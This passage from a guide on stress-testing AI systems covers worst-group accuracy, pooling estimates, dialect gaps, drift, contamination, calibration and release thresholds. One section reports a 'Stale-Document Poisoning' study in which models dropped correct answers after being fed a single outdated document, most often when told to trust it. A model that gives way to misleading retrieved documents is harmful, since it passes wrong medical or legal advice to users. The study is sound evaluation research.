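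Himmelreich and colleagues mention a method by Cherian and Candès that uses a bootstrap to bound performance in many groups at once. The bootstrap can give tighter bounds than Bonferroni when the groups overlap, because their errors are then correlated.

A test that passes a model only if every group passes its own test at the 5% level needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If a group's true accuracy is below the requirement, that group has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that every group passes is also at most 5%. However, a good model will often fail when there are many small groups.

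Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to look for groups whose results differ from others'. With ten groups, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. This finds at least as many differences as plain Bonferroni while giving the same protection against false alarms.

*meval* limits the number of tests by comparing each group with its opposite instead of with every other group. For women under 25, the opposite is everyone who is neither female nor under 25. This leaves out young men and older women, so a significant result could be due to sex, age or the combination.

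### Why the lowest score is too low

Even without a significance test, picking the lowest score creates a bias. In any sample, the lowest score is no higher than the score of the truly worst group, so its expected value can't exceed that group's true accuracy. Rajkumar (2022), in *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*, points out this problem in measures of fairness in the job market. It is worst when there are many small groups with similar accuracy. If every group has a true accuracy of 80%, the expected lowest scores are:

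| Number of groups | Examples in each | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 71% |
| 100 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 400 | 77% |

The assistant's score of 60% has almost no such bias, because group C scored 20 points below the next-worst group and chance would rarely change which of the two scores lower.

Some published worst-group accuracies probably depend on a handful of examples. NICO++, one of the image datasets that Yang and colleagues used, crosses 60 classes with 6 attributes to make 360 groups. Several training methods had a worst-group accuracy of exactly 33.3% or 25.0% in all three runs, as you would expect if the test groups contained only a few images. An eight-point difference between two methods might then be due to a single image.

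One remedy is to choose the worst group on one half of the data and score it on the other. Rajkumar describes a version that wastes less data:

1. Divide the examples into several folds.
2. For each fold, find the lowest-scoring group on all the other folds.
3. Score that group on the fold left out.
4. Average the results.

Choosing the lowest-scoring group on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half gives 80% on average when ten groups all have a true accuracy of 80%. When the groups differ, this method overestimates worst-group accuracy because it sometimes selects the wrong group. Suppose one group of 50 examples has a true accuracy of 70% and nine others have 80%. The ordinary lowest score averages about 68%, while the split method averages about 76% because the first half identifies the worst group only 40% of the time. Reporting both figures is sensible, since on average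 the true value lies between them.

Searching makes the downward bias worse, as in the table's second row. It also tempts the tester to invent an explanation for the lowest-scoring group, a practice Sutariya and Petersen call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). The tester needs new examples to check such a group, as with the subsets that OODSelect finds.

### Pooling related groups

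Collecting 369 examples from each of hundreds of groups is seldom possible. An alternative is to let similar groups inform each other's estimates. In its simplest form, this means pulling each group's observed accuracy towards the overall figure:

pooled estimate = overall + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_g) ] × (observed − overall).

Here τ is the spread of the true accuracies between groups, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and n_g is the number of examples in group g. If overall accuracy is 90%, σ² is 0.09. With τ at 10 points, a group with an observed accuracy of 50% gets a pooled estimate of 69% if it has 10 examples and 51% if it has 250.

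Herlihy and colleagues refine this with structured regression, which predicts each group's score from its attributes. The model has a term for every single attribute, such as "over 80", and another for every full combination. It can also use other facts about the group, such as its average number of hospital visits. The fitting procedure minimises

Σ (predicted − observed)² / variance + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the terms).

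The model reproduces each group's own score when λ = 0 and gives every group the same estimate when λ is very large. Cross-validation picks a value in between, so a combination gets a large term of its own only if the data support it.

To test structured regression, the team trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, drew samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true values. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should. An earlier method's intervals were even narrower but missed the true values too often.

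Herlihy and colleagues found that the rate at which the model missed patients who returned did not differ significantly between groups. They attribute this to the small samples and warn against reading it as proof of equal performance.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also adds up the effects of attributes, but treats each effect as a draw from a normal distribution. With sex and age as the attributes, a group's error rate is the sum of a shared shift, an effect for its sex, an effect for its age and an effect for the combination. SureMap sets how large each kind of effect is likely to be using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the pooled figures without needing the true ones. The group averages then move towards values that fit this pattern, and groups with less data move further.

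The method needs only each group's average and size and an estimate of the variance, so several customers of the same model can share results without sharing their data. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on census data from California and tested it on 50 other states and territories. When each test used a tenth of the data, pooling information across the states and territories roughly halved the typical estimation error compared with scoring each one separately, and it improved the estimates for all but two. On speech recognition, pooling made the errors two to three and a half times smaller.

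However, Khodak and colleagues warn that pooling makes groups look more alike. If the true accuracy of the group of 10 in the earlier example is 50%, its pooled estimate will be about 19 points too high on average. Pooling therefore overstates accuracy most for the small group that the test was meant to find. Reports should show a pooled estimate beside the group's own score and interval, and a safety requirement should not rest on the pooled estimate alone.

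### Gaps in image-text models

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested 11 foundation models on nine benchmarks. The table shows the results for one version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP chose the class whose description best fitted the image, without any training on the task. The last column shows the results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's output.

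| Benchmark | Groups within each class | Zero-shot: average / worst | Linear classifier: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 92% / 37% | 94% / 8% |
| CelebA | a person's hair colour or gender | 82% / 74% | 95% / 12% |
| Living-17 | kinds of animal, such as gibbon and gorilla | 87% / 6% | 91% / 53% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | source of the picture | 70% / 39% | 78% / 51% |

The largest gap was 80.7 points, on Living-17, where one kind of animal scored 6%. Chance alone could hardly explain a score that low, even though one of so many kinds would score low by chance.

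CelebA is the most worrying case for a company that tunes a model on its own data. Training the linear classifier raised average accuracy by 13 points but cut worst-group accuracy from 74% to 12%. Someone who looked only at the average would have approved the change. The training groups were very uneven in size. Within one class, the larger group had 22,880 images and the smaller had 1,387. On Living-17, where the groups were nearly equal in size, the same kind of training greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

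Zhang and Ré got better results by training a small network to bring images of the same class closer together in CLIP's output, especially those that started far apart. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56 points over zero-shot classification on the nine benchmarks.

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues compared CLIP models of several sizes and language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened as the models grew. Telling a model to ignore the shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CelebA, lowered it by 6 on a set of online comments, and changed it by 2 points or less on the other two benchmarks.

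Yang and colleagues, however, found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues then trained their models on each task, while Setlur and colleagues used theirs zero-shot. When Setlur and colleagues instead trained a classifier on CLIP's output to do well on the worst group, larger models did better. Scale seems to give a classifier better information, but a zero-shot model may still rely on the shortcut.

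### Dialects, cultures and newer models

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. For example, "She is always studying" could become "She always be studying". They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all small models even then. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they report losses of 7 to 20 points in African American and Singaporean English, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard American English. (The individual results run from 8 to 22 points.)

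Counting only the correct answers a model loses when the dialect changes misses the ones it gains. In an extreme case, Gemma-2B lost 22% of its correct answers when the questions were in Singaporean English, yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. With four choices per question, 34% isn't far above guessing, and a guess can easily change when the wording does. GPT-4o-mini lost 11% of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, from 71.5% to 68.7%. The overall change is the relevant one for worst-group accuracy. The share of correct answers lost shows how often the same person might get a different answer by writing in another dialect.

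Text written by people may be harder for models than these rewritten questions. Pan and colleagues cite another study in which performance fell further on human-written African American English than on text from the same program. They also found that three grammar rules, including the use of "y'all", each accounted for at least 45% of the performance loss on the questions they applied to.

Models' cultural knowledge can vary widely by country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. These figures come from an earlier study and may not hold for current models.

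*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 image-and-text models on social customs in 16 countries. Each item was a pair of pictures that differed in one detail, such as a gift of three or four fish in Japan, where the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model had to classify each picture as fitting, offensive or neutral. Gemini 3 Flash got both pictures right in 25% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 23%, compared with 11% for random guessing. The paper calls this measure "group accuracy", but it is different from worst-group accuracy. Models did worst on countries including India, Indonesia and Kenya. The number of pairs ranged from 92 for the United States to 410 for Vietnam. At 25% accuracy, 92 pairs give a margin of error of about 9 points, so small differences between countries could be due to chance.

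Current models have high average scores on simple tasks, but their errors are still unevenly spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports results for 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 short problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The probability of getting a whole family right, with four attempts at each variant, averaged 86%.

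If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time. The higher figure means that the errors cluster in certain families, a pattern that group testing can find. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, but only 58% of the problems included an image. The error rate was therefore at least about twice as high with an image as without one. Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results overstate how often these models fail on ordinary requests.

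### Group size, levelling down and precision

Worst-group accuracy does not depend on group size, so a group that sends one question in a thousand can determine the whole score. Weighting each group's shortfall by the group's size would fix this but remove much of the protection for minorities. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a rule by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies the difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy by the group's share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.01 for this product, a model could get every answer wrong for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass.

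The weighted rule also discourages data collection. Suppose a model has 15% accuracy on one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007, which is within the tolerance. If the developers collect enough examples to raise its share to 20%, the gap becomes 0.14 and the model fails, even though its accuracy on the group hasn't changed. It is better to leave the minimum unweighted and print each group's size next to its accuracy, so that readers can judge how many people are affected.

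A second objection is that the minimum can reward levelling down, or making some groups worse off without much benefit to anyone. A model with 61% accuracy on all three of the assistant's groups would beat the assistant on worst-group accuracy, 61% to 60%, but would get only 61% of deployment questions right instead of 80%. Measures of equality are even more vulnerable to this problem. Rajkumar analyses the ratio of the lowest group's result to the highest, which US employment regulators expect to be at least 0.8. The assistant's ratio is 60/95, or 0.63. Its developers could raise the ratio to 0.8 without helping any group, by reducing accuracy on groups A and B to 75%.

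Himmelreich and colleagues suggest treating fairness as good enough results for every group, rather than equal results. A team can set a required accuracy for every group, then choose the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that meet it. This removes most of the incentive to equalize results by lowering accuracy for the better-served groups, but someone has to justify the required level.

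Worst-group accuracy can also conflict with other measures. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, taken for the class where it is lowest. The reason is easiest to see with a rare disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have it:

| Model | Sick patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Worst-group accuracy | Share of alarms that are right |
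|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 12 of 20 | 970 of 980 | 60% | 55% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 18 of 20 | 882 of 980 | 90% | 16% |

The second model is much better on worst-group accuracy, but five out of six of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Finding six more patients may justify repeat blood tests, but it would not justify unnecessary surgery.

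Often the only difference between two such models is the threshold at which they flag a case. Sutariya and Petersen tested a model that labels chest X-rays, including with "no finding" when nothing is wrong. Among patients with an abnormality, the rate at which it correctly withheld that label differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, did not. Raythatha and colleagues tested models for detecting bowel injury. A competition-winning ensemble and MedCLIP both had an AUC of 0.64, but the ensemble found only 40% of the bowel injuries, while MedCLIP found 90%. The ensemble correctly ruled out bowel injury in 88% of patients with other injuries, compared with 33% for MedCLIP. Testers should therefore choose the threshold that the product will use before comparing models on their worst groups.

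## Testing for drift over time

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mix of the listed groups, but only while accuracy within each group stays the same. Over months or years, both the mix and the accuracies can change. To detect these changes, testers need to keep the date of every test item and score the model separately for each period.

Splitting the data at random across dates hides drift because the test set mixes earlier and later months. Suppose the invented assistant's mix of questions had shifted gradually, so that its accuracy fell by 2 points a month, from 90% in the first month to 80% in the sixth. On a random sample from all six months, it would score about 85%. That is correct for the whole period, but 5 points too high for the latest month and 7 too high for the next one if the trend continues.

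A time-ordered test keeps the past and the future apart:

1. Fix a cutoff date. Use only data from before it to fine-tune the model, choose the prompt and adjust the confidence.
2. Divide the labelled examples from after that date into successive periods, with the same number in each.
3. Score the unchanged model on every period, recording accuracy, calibration error and refusals.
4. Plot each measure against time, with confidence intervals.

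Each month needs the same number of labeled questions because expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward, especially in small samples. A perfectly calibrated assistant would average an ECE of about 1% on 1,000 questions but 3% on 100, so a month with few labels could look badly calibrated. The plot also needs a separate line for refusals because they can rise as accuracy falls. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of models' recall of world events, found more refusals and lower accuracy for events from 2023 to 2025, around and after the models' training cutoffs.

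The prompt has to stay the same too, including any date in it. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that results varied when only the current date in the system prompt changed, although repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers. If the product inserts the current date, the tester should score each period twice, once with a fixed date and once with the date the product would have inserted at the time.

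### Three causes of a changing score

A score can change because users send new kinds of input, because the right answers have changed, or because the model saw the older test items in training. The plot looks the same in all three cases, but different checks can tell them apart:

| Cause | Check | Can importance weights correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Reweight the older items to match the new period's inputs, and compare the scores | Yes, if the older items include similar inputs |
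| Changed answers | Mark the older items again with a current answer key | No |
| Older items seen in training | Compare with a model whose training ended before the items appeared | No |

Weighting can't correct for contamination, which occurs when test questions were in the training data, because it carries the inflated scores over to the target. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 50 validation questions from second-language writers were in its training data, and it got all 10 right. It then got only 20 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy on this group is probably nearer 50% than the measured 60%. Using 50% lowers the weighted estimate for deployment from 80% to 77%.

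### Contamination and the training cutoff

The usual way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, supports this comparison by regularly adding new problems and recording their release dates. Some models did worse on problems released after their cutoffs, and many people took this as a sign that the models had memorised the older problems.

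In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which solutions worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had been less accurate on original problems dated after the cutoff, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded versions. The team also tested models on two kinds of question based on the same dated scientific papers. After the cutoff, accuracy usually fell on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, but it rose by an average of 2.2 points on reasoning questions written by a language model.

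The lack of a drop doesn't prove a test is clean. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. Rewording had made the model's exposure to the papers harder to detect.

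A drop in performance after the training cutoff doesn't prove contamination. Training data can legitimately provide more information about the period just before the cutoff, and that information goes out of date. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five models still failed the usual contamination check, which compared results on earlier and later questions.

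They also proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. From scores and dates alone, contamination could account for none of a model's success on the older questions or for all of it. Measuring it requires outside information, and Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get it:

- If the cutoff is known, look for a sudden jump in error at that date. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff.
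- Find a similar model that cannot have seen any of the questions. If the tested model's error rises by 0.05 between the two periods and the clean model's rises by 0.03, the estimated effect of contamination is 0.02.

The second method fails if the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, because the estimate then counts the tested model's legitimate advantage as contamination.

Even partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance if it had seen nothing about the outcome, and the event then happens. The squared error is 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

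Results for current models are ambiguous in the same way. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which uses puzzles written by people, compared nine models on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and on the newest ones. Every model did worse on the new puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%, and Sonnet 5.5 by 16 points. But the stated cutoffs of Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 are late enough to cover the newest puzzles, so contamination of the old ones alone cannot explain their drops. Newer puzzles may simply be harder, especially for weaker models. The newest set had only 56 puzzles, and just three of the nine drops were more than twice their standard error.

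These checks also depend on knowing a model's training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff dates stated by developers with those in the models' own answers and those inferred from tests of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the test found two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Testers should therefore leave a gap of several months after the stated cutoff and never rely on the model's own answer for the date.

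### Forecasting the next score

The 2022 benchmark Wild-Time covers natural shifts over time in several fields. One of its tasks is to sort 2 million paper titles from 2007 to 2022 into 172 subject categories. Thomas and colleagues used this task and 11 other time-stamped datasets to study how well past scores predict the next one.

The datasets covered medicine, finance, law, patents, software flaws and news. The 19 open models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with six Qwen3 models counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The team scored each model on each dataset for every year and, on ten datasets, for every month. They then predicted each period's score using only earlier periods, and repeated the monthly predictions with published LiveCodeBench results for 28 models.

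These are the average errors of four forecasting methods, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Forecast | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period's score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Exponential smoothing averages scores, giving older ones progressively less weight. Chronos-2 is a model trained to forecast many kinds of time series. Using the latest score instead of the all-time average reduced the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench.

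On the 12 datasets, the reduction in error is only about a point a year or half a point a month. That matters when choosing between close competitors, but it is much smaller than the losses from a new microscope or heavy cloud. The reduction on LiveCodeBench is much larger, but so is the remaining error, at 8.5 points. LiveCodeBench averages about 44 problems a month, so chance alone could move a model's score by several points.

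Contamination could have exaggerated the LiveCodeBench result, since inflated scores on old problems would make the all-time average too high. Thomas and colleagues checked this by taking both the history and the score to predict only from months after each model's cutoff. The latest score still reduced the error by 39.0%.

Drift doesn't always lower scores. The two GPT-5.6 models declined on citations but improved on news. For both models and both tasks, older scores gave worse forecasts. The news questions end in 2020, long before these models came out, so events after the cutoff cannot explain the news trend. In the citation task, the model chooses among all the papers an article cites, so longer reference lists could make newer items harder without any loss of knowledge. Thomas and colleagues found a similar improvement over time for two Gemma 3 models that sorted true from fake Reddit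 posts with images.

They also measured how the date of the training text affects a model. They trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year's text from three large web collections, and tested every model on every year. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for a model trained on year s. The excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and testing, and it grew faster when the test year came later. In other words, moving forward in time cost more than moving backward. A model that does well on old text may therefore do worse on text from equally far in the future.

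Part of this comes from how the web text was collected. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, which expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. The experiment also measured how well small models predict text, and those results may not carry over to the accuracy of a large assistant.

### Why the latest score can pick the wrong model

Old results can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. On the Wild-Time task, the all-time average ranked Llama-3.1-70B first in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. This happened because years from before Qwen3 took the lead still dominated the average. Across the datasets, the time-aware methods roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

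The latest score forecast monthly accuracy better than the all-time average did, but it led to worse monthly choices of model. To find out why, Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into the average error for all 19 models and the part specific to one model. If next month's questions are 5 points harder for every model, all the forecasts are 5 points too high but the ranking is still right. Only the model-specific part can change the choice. Removing the shared part shrank the latest score's monthly advantage over the all-time average from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2, which did improve monthly choices, still had an advantage of 23.3%.

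The latest month is a good guide to how hard the work has become, but a single month has too few examples to compare two similar models reliably, and a small lead is often due to chance.

### How much past data to pool

A team that labels a few questions each month has to decide how many months of results to average. Averaging over more months makes the estimate less noisy, but it may also make it out of date.

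In the invented example, accuracy falls by 2 points a month and now stands at 80%. An average over the last k months is therefore k − 1 points too high. The table shows the typical total error, which combines this bias with the standard error:

| Window | Too high by | 25 labels a month | 100 labels a month | 1,000 labels a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 points | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 1 point | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
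| 3 months | 2 points | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 3 points | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 5 points | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

With 25 labels a month, the best window is three or four months. With 100, it is two or three months, and with 1,000, there is no reason to use more than two.

A real team doesn't know how fast accuracy is falling. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a way to choose the window from the data. They start from a bound on the error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

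error ≤ φ + σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / B) + 2 ln(2/δ) / (3B).

Here φ is the largest difference between the current true accuracy and that of any period in the window, B is the number of labelled examples in the window, and σ² is their average variance. The first term measures staleness and the other two measure noise. A longer window can only increase φ, but it also increases B.

Since φ is unknown, the algorithm estimates it by comparing each window with all the shorter ones. It takes the difference between each pair's averages and subtracts an allowance for the noise in both. It treats any remainder as evidence that the longer window is stale. The algorithm then picks the window with the lowest sum of estimated staleness and noise. Han and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best possible value of the bound.

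That guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the algorithm is designed to detect changes that stand out from the noise, and a slow, steady decline may not. Suppose the assistant's six monthly scores, with 100 labels each, exactly matched their true values. The six-month average would be 5 points above the latest month. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the noise allowance would be about 13 points, so the algorithm would not flag the older data as stale. It would pool all six months and report 85%. Looking at the plot or fitting a trend would help reveal such a decline.

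Han and colleagues tested the method on choosing between models. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for estimating the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which changed slowly, and four months for predicting apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly. The adaptive method did slightly worse than the best window on prices and about 40% worse on papers, but much better than the worst window on both. The adaptive method is therefore useful when nobody knows the best window in advance.

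To compare two models, the algorithm can be applied to the difference between their losses on the same examples. If a month of harder examples raises both losses equally, the difference stays the same, so a longer window is safe. The team may therefore be able to fix the problem with monthly choices by using a short window to estimate accuracy and a longer one to compare models.

### Calibration after the training cutoff

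There is little evidence on whether calibration gets worse for questions dated after a model's cutoff. The most direct comparison is by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned published discoveries into forecasting questions and calculated ECE separately for discoveries from before and after each model's cutoff. These are the results for 500 discoveries, without web search:

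| Model | Discoveries before / after | Multiple choice | Real claims | Altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 377 / 123 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.338 → 0.211 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 / 381 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.497 → 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 214 / 286 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.187 → 0.193 |

On multiple-choice questions, calibration got worse for one model, improved for another and hardly changed for the third. The other two columns are harder to interpret. They come from yes-or-no questions on whether a result would be achieved by a given date, and the right answer was always yes for real claims and always no for altered ones. A model that tends to answer no will look badly calibrated on the real claims and better on the altered ones, whatever the date. Some groups also have so few questions that differences of a few hundredths could be due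 to chance.

Other studies cover only questions from after the cutoff. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market, all settled after October 1, 2025. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Without a comparison set from before the cutoff, these errors cannot be attributed to the date of the questions.

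The figure for GPT-5.2 is also doubtful. GPT-5.2 was asked for its confidence that the answer was yes, and it gave a number below 50% only once. If those numbers had been its confidence in yes, its answer would have been yes almost every time, and it would have been right on about 40% of the questions, the share that ended in yes. It was right on 65%. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no, which would make the calibration figure meaningless.

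A model may remain confident about facts that have changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual uncertainty signals do not reliably separate outdated knowledge from other errors, especially when the model answers confidently. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states did find a signal of such changes that was almost unrelated to the signals for uncertainty and correctness. A model can therefore contain some information that a fact may be out of date without lowering its confidence.

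A later cutoff helps, but may not be enough. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, found that false alarms rose for papers published after the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-alarm rate of 59.5%, while a larger Gemini model with a similar cutoff did much better. The paper attributes the difference to later training, which can teach a model to express uncertainty. Until there is better evidence, a team that relies on confidence scores should measure ECE on its own recent questions.

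### Retrieval and outdated sources

Many products look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model access to facts from after its training, but its answers can become outdated when the documents do. *HoH* (2025) found that the retrieval systems it tested returned outdated information more than half the time, and that this information harmed the answers far more than irrelevant passages did.

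Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured the harm from outdated documents using 317 official rules and recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had since been reversed. They asked the model about each one without any documents, kept the questions it answered correctly, and then added a single outdated document. Without an instruction to trust the document, Llama models abandoned 30% of their correct answers and Qwen models 37%. With that instruction, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

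These rates apply when the outdated document has reached the model. How often that happens depends on the product's search system and how well its owners maintain the collection.

Adding dates to the documents helped only a little. Ahmed and colleagues kept 50 of the old documents unchanged and varied the stated date of the question, so that the advice was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. Models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also gave the date when the advice expired, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A search system that favoured newer documents reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10 points, as long as the dates were accurate.

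A time-ordered test of a product that answers questions from a document collection has to save a dated copy of the collection along with the questions. The tester can then run the latest questions twice, once with the old collection and once with the current one. If accuracy is low only with the old collection, the documents need updating more often. If it is low with both, the tester should check whether the current collection contains the right answers before blaming the model.

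## Designing and running the stress test

A product can get worse because its users change, because its documents go out of date or because someone changes its settings. A stress test checks for these problems together in order to settle a decision, such as whether to release the product. Testers should make most of their choices before they see any results, in roughly this order:

1. State the decision, the threshold for each measure and what will follow from each verdict.
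2. Describe the target: its users, its period, the expected mix of inputs and one or two harsher mixes.
3. Freeze the system, including its prompt, settings and documents.
4. List the groups and stress axes, and set a quota of labels for each group.
5. Divide the label budget between a random sample of deployment inputs and extra examples from groups that are short of labels.
6. Run the system and calculate accuracy, calibration error and the accuracy of each group.
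7. Audit the weighted estimates against the random deployment sample.
8. Apply the thresholds, and write down what would require a new test.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also starts from an organisation's objectives and builds a customised assessment in four stages.

### Setting the rules in advance

Thresholds belong in the first step because a team that has seen a score of 73% can easily persuade itself that 70% was always enough. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes this as selection bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends preregistration, in which the team documents and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts working with the model.

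The thresholds should reflect the consequences of right and wrong answers. Suppose the health service in the invented example judges that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The assistant then does as much good as harm at 75% accuracy, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Setting a minimum of 60% for one group implies that, for that group, a wrong answer does only 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The service would have to justify this, for example by showing that the group currently waits much longer for a nurse.

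*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical decision tools, allows three verdicts. A measure passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is otherwise inconclusive. The paper presents its default limits, such as a calibration error of at most 10 points in every subgroup, as starting values for users to adjust. The framework leaves subgroups of fewer than 30 patients out of the verdict, so a model can pass without good evidence about them. It is safer to call such groups undecided.

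The health service sets three rules:

- Accuracy on the deployment mix must be at least 75%.
- Importance-weighted calibration error (IW-ECE) must be at most 5%.
- Accuracy must be at least 60% in every group.

The stress test uses the ends of the confidence intervals to assess accuracy, but only the point estimate for importance-weighted expected calibration error (IW-ECE), because noise pushes its bootstrap interval upwards. The expected mix is 40% routine questions (group A), 30% long multi-part questions (group B) and 30% questions from second-language writers (group C). On a harsher mix of 20% A, 30% B and 50% C, the accuracy estimated from the old labels is only 73%. The service should decide now whether that result would block the release or only require it to monitor group C's share of questions.

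### Graded stress axes

A single shifted test set covers one set of conditions. A stress axis varies one condition in steps, so testers can find where a measure crosses its threshold.

| Axis | Possible levels | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to images or text | None, then the median, 95th percentile and worst damage in the logs | A person can still answer |
| Prompt wording | The product's own prompt and several rewordings | All versions ask for the same thing |
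| Language | Each main language, with first- and second-language writers | A fluent speaker has checked the answer key |
| Input length | Quarters of the range of lengths in the logs | Longer inputs are real ones, not padded short ones |

Severity levels taken from the logs keep the test relevant, unlike the top level in the satellite study, at which cloud hid the whole image. Language has no natural order of severity, so its levels work like groups. Someone should check that altering an input has not changed the right answer, as Wan and Wang did for a sample of 300 altered questions in *M3-Test* (2026).

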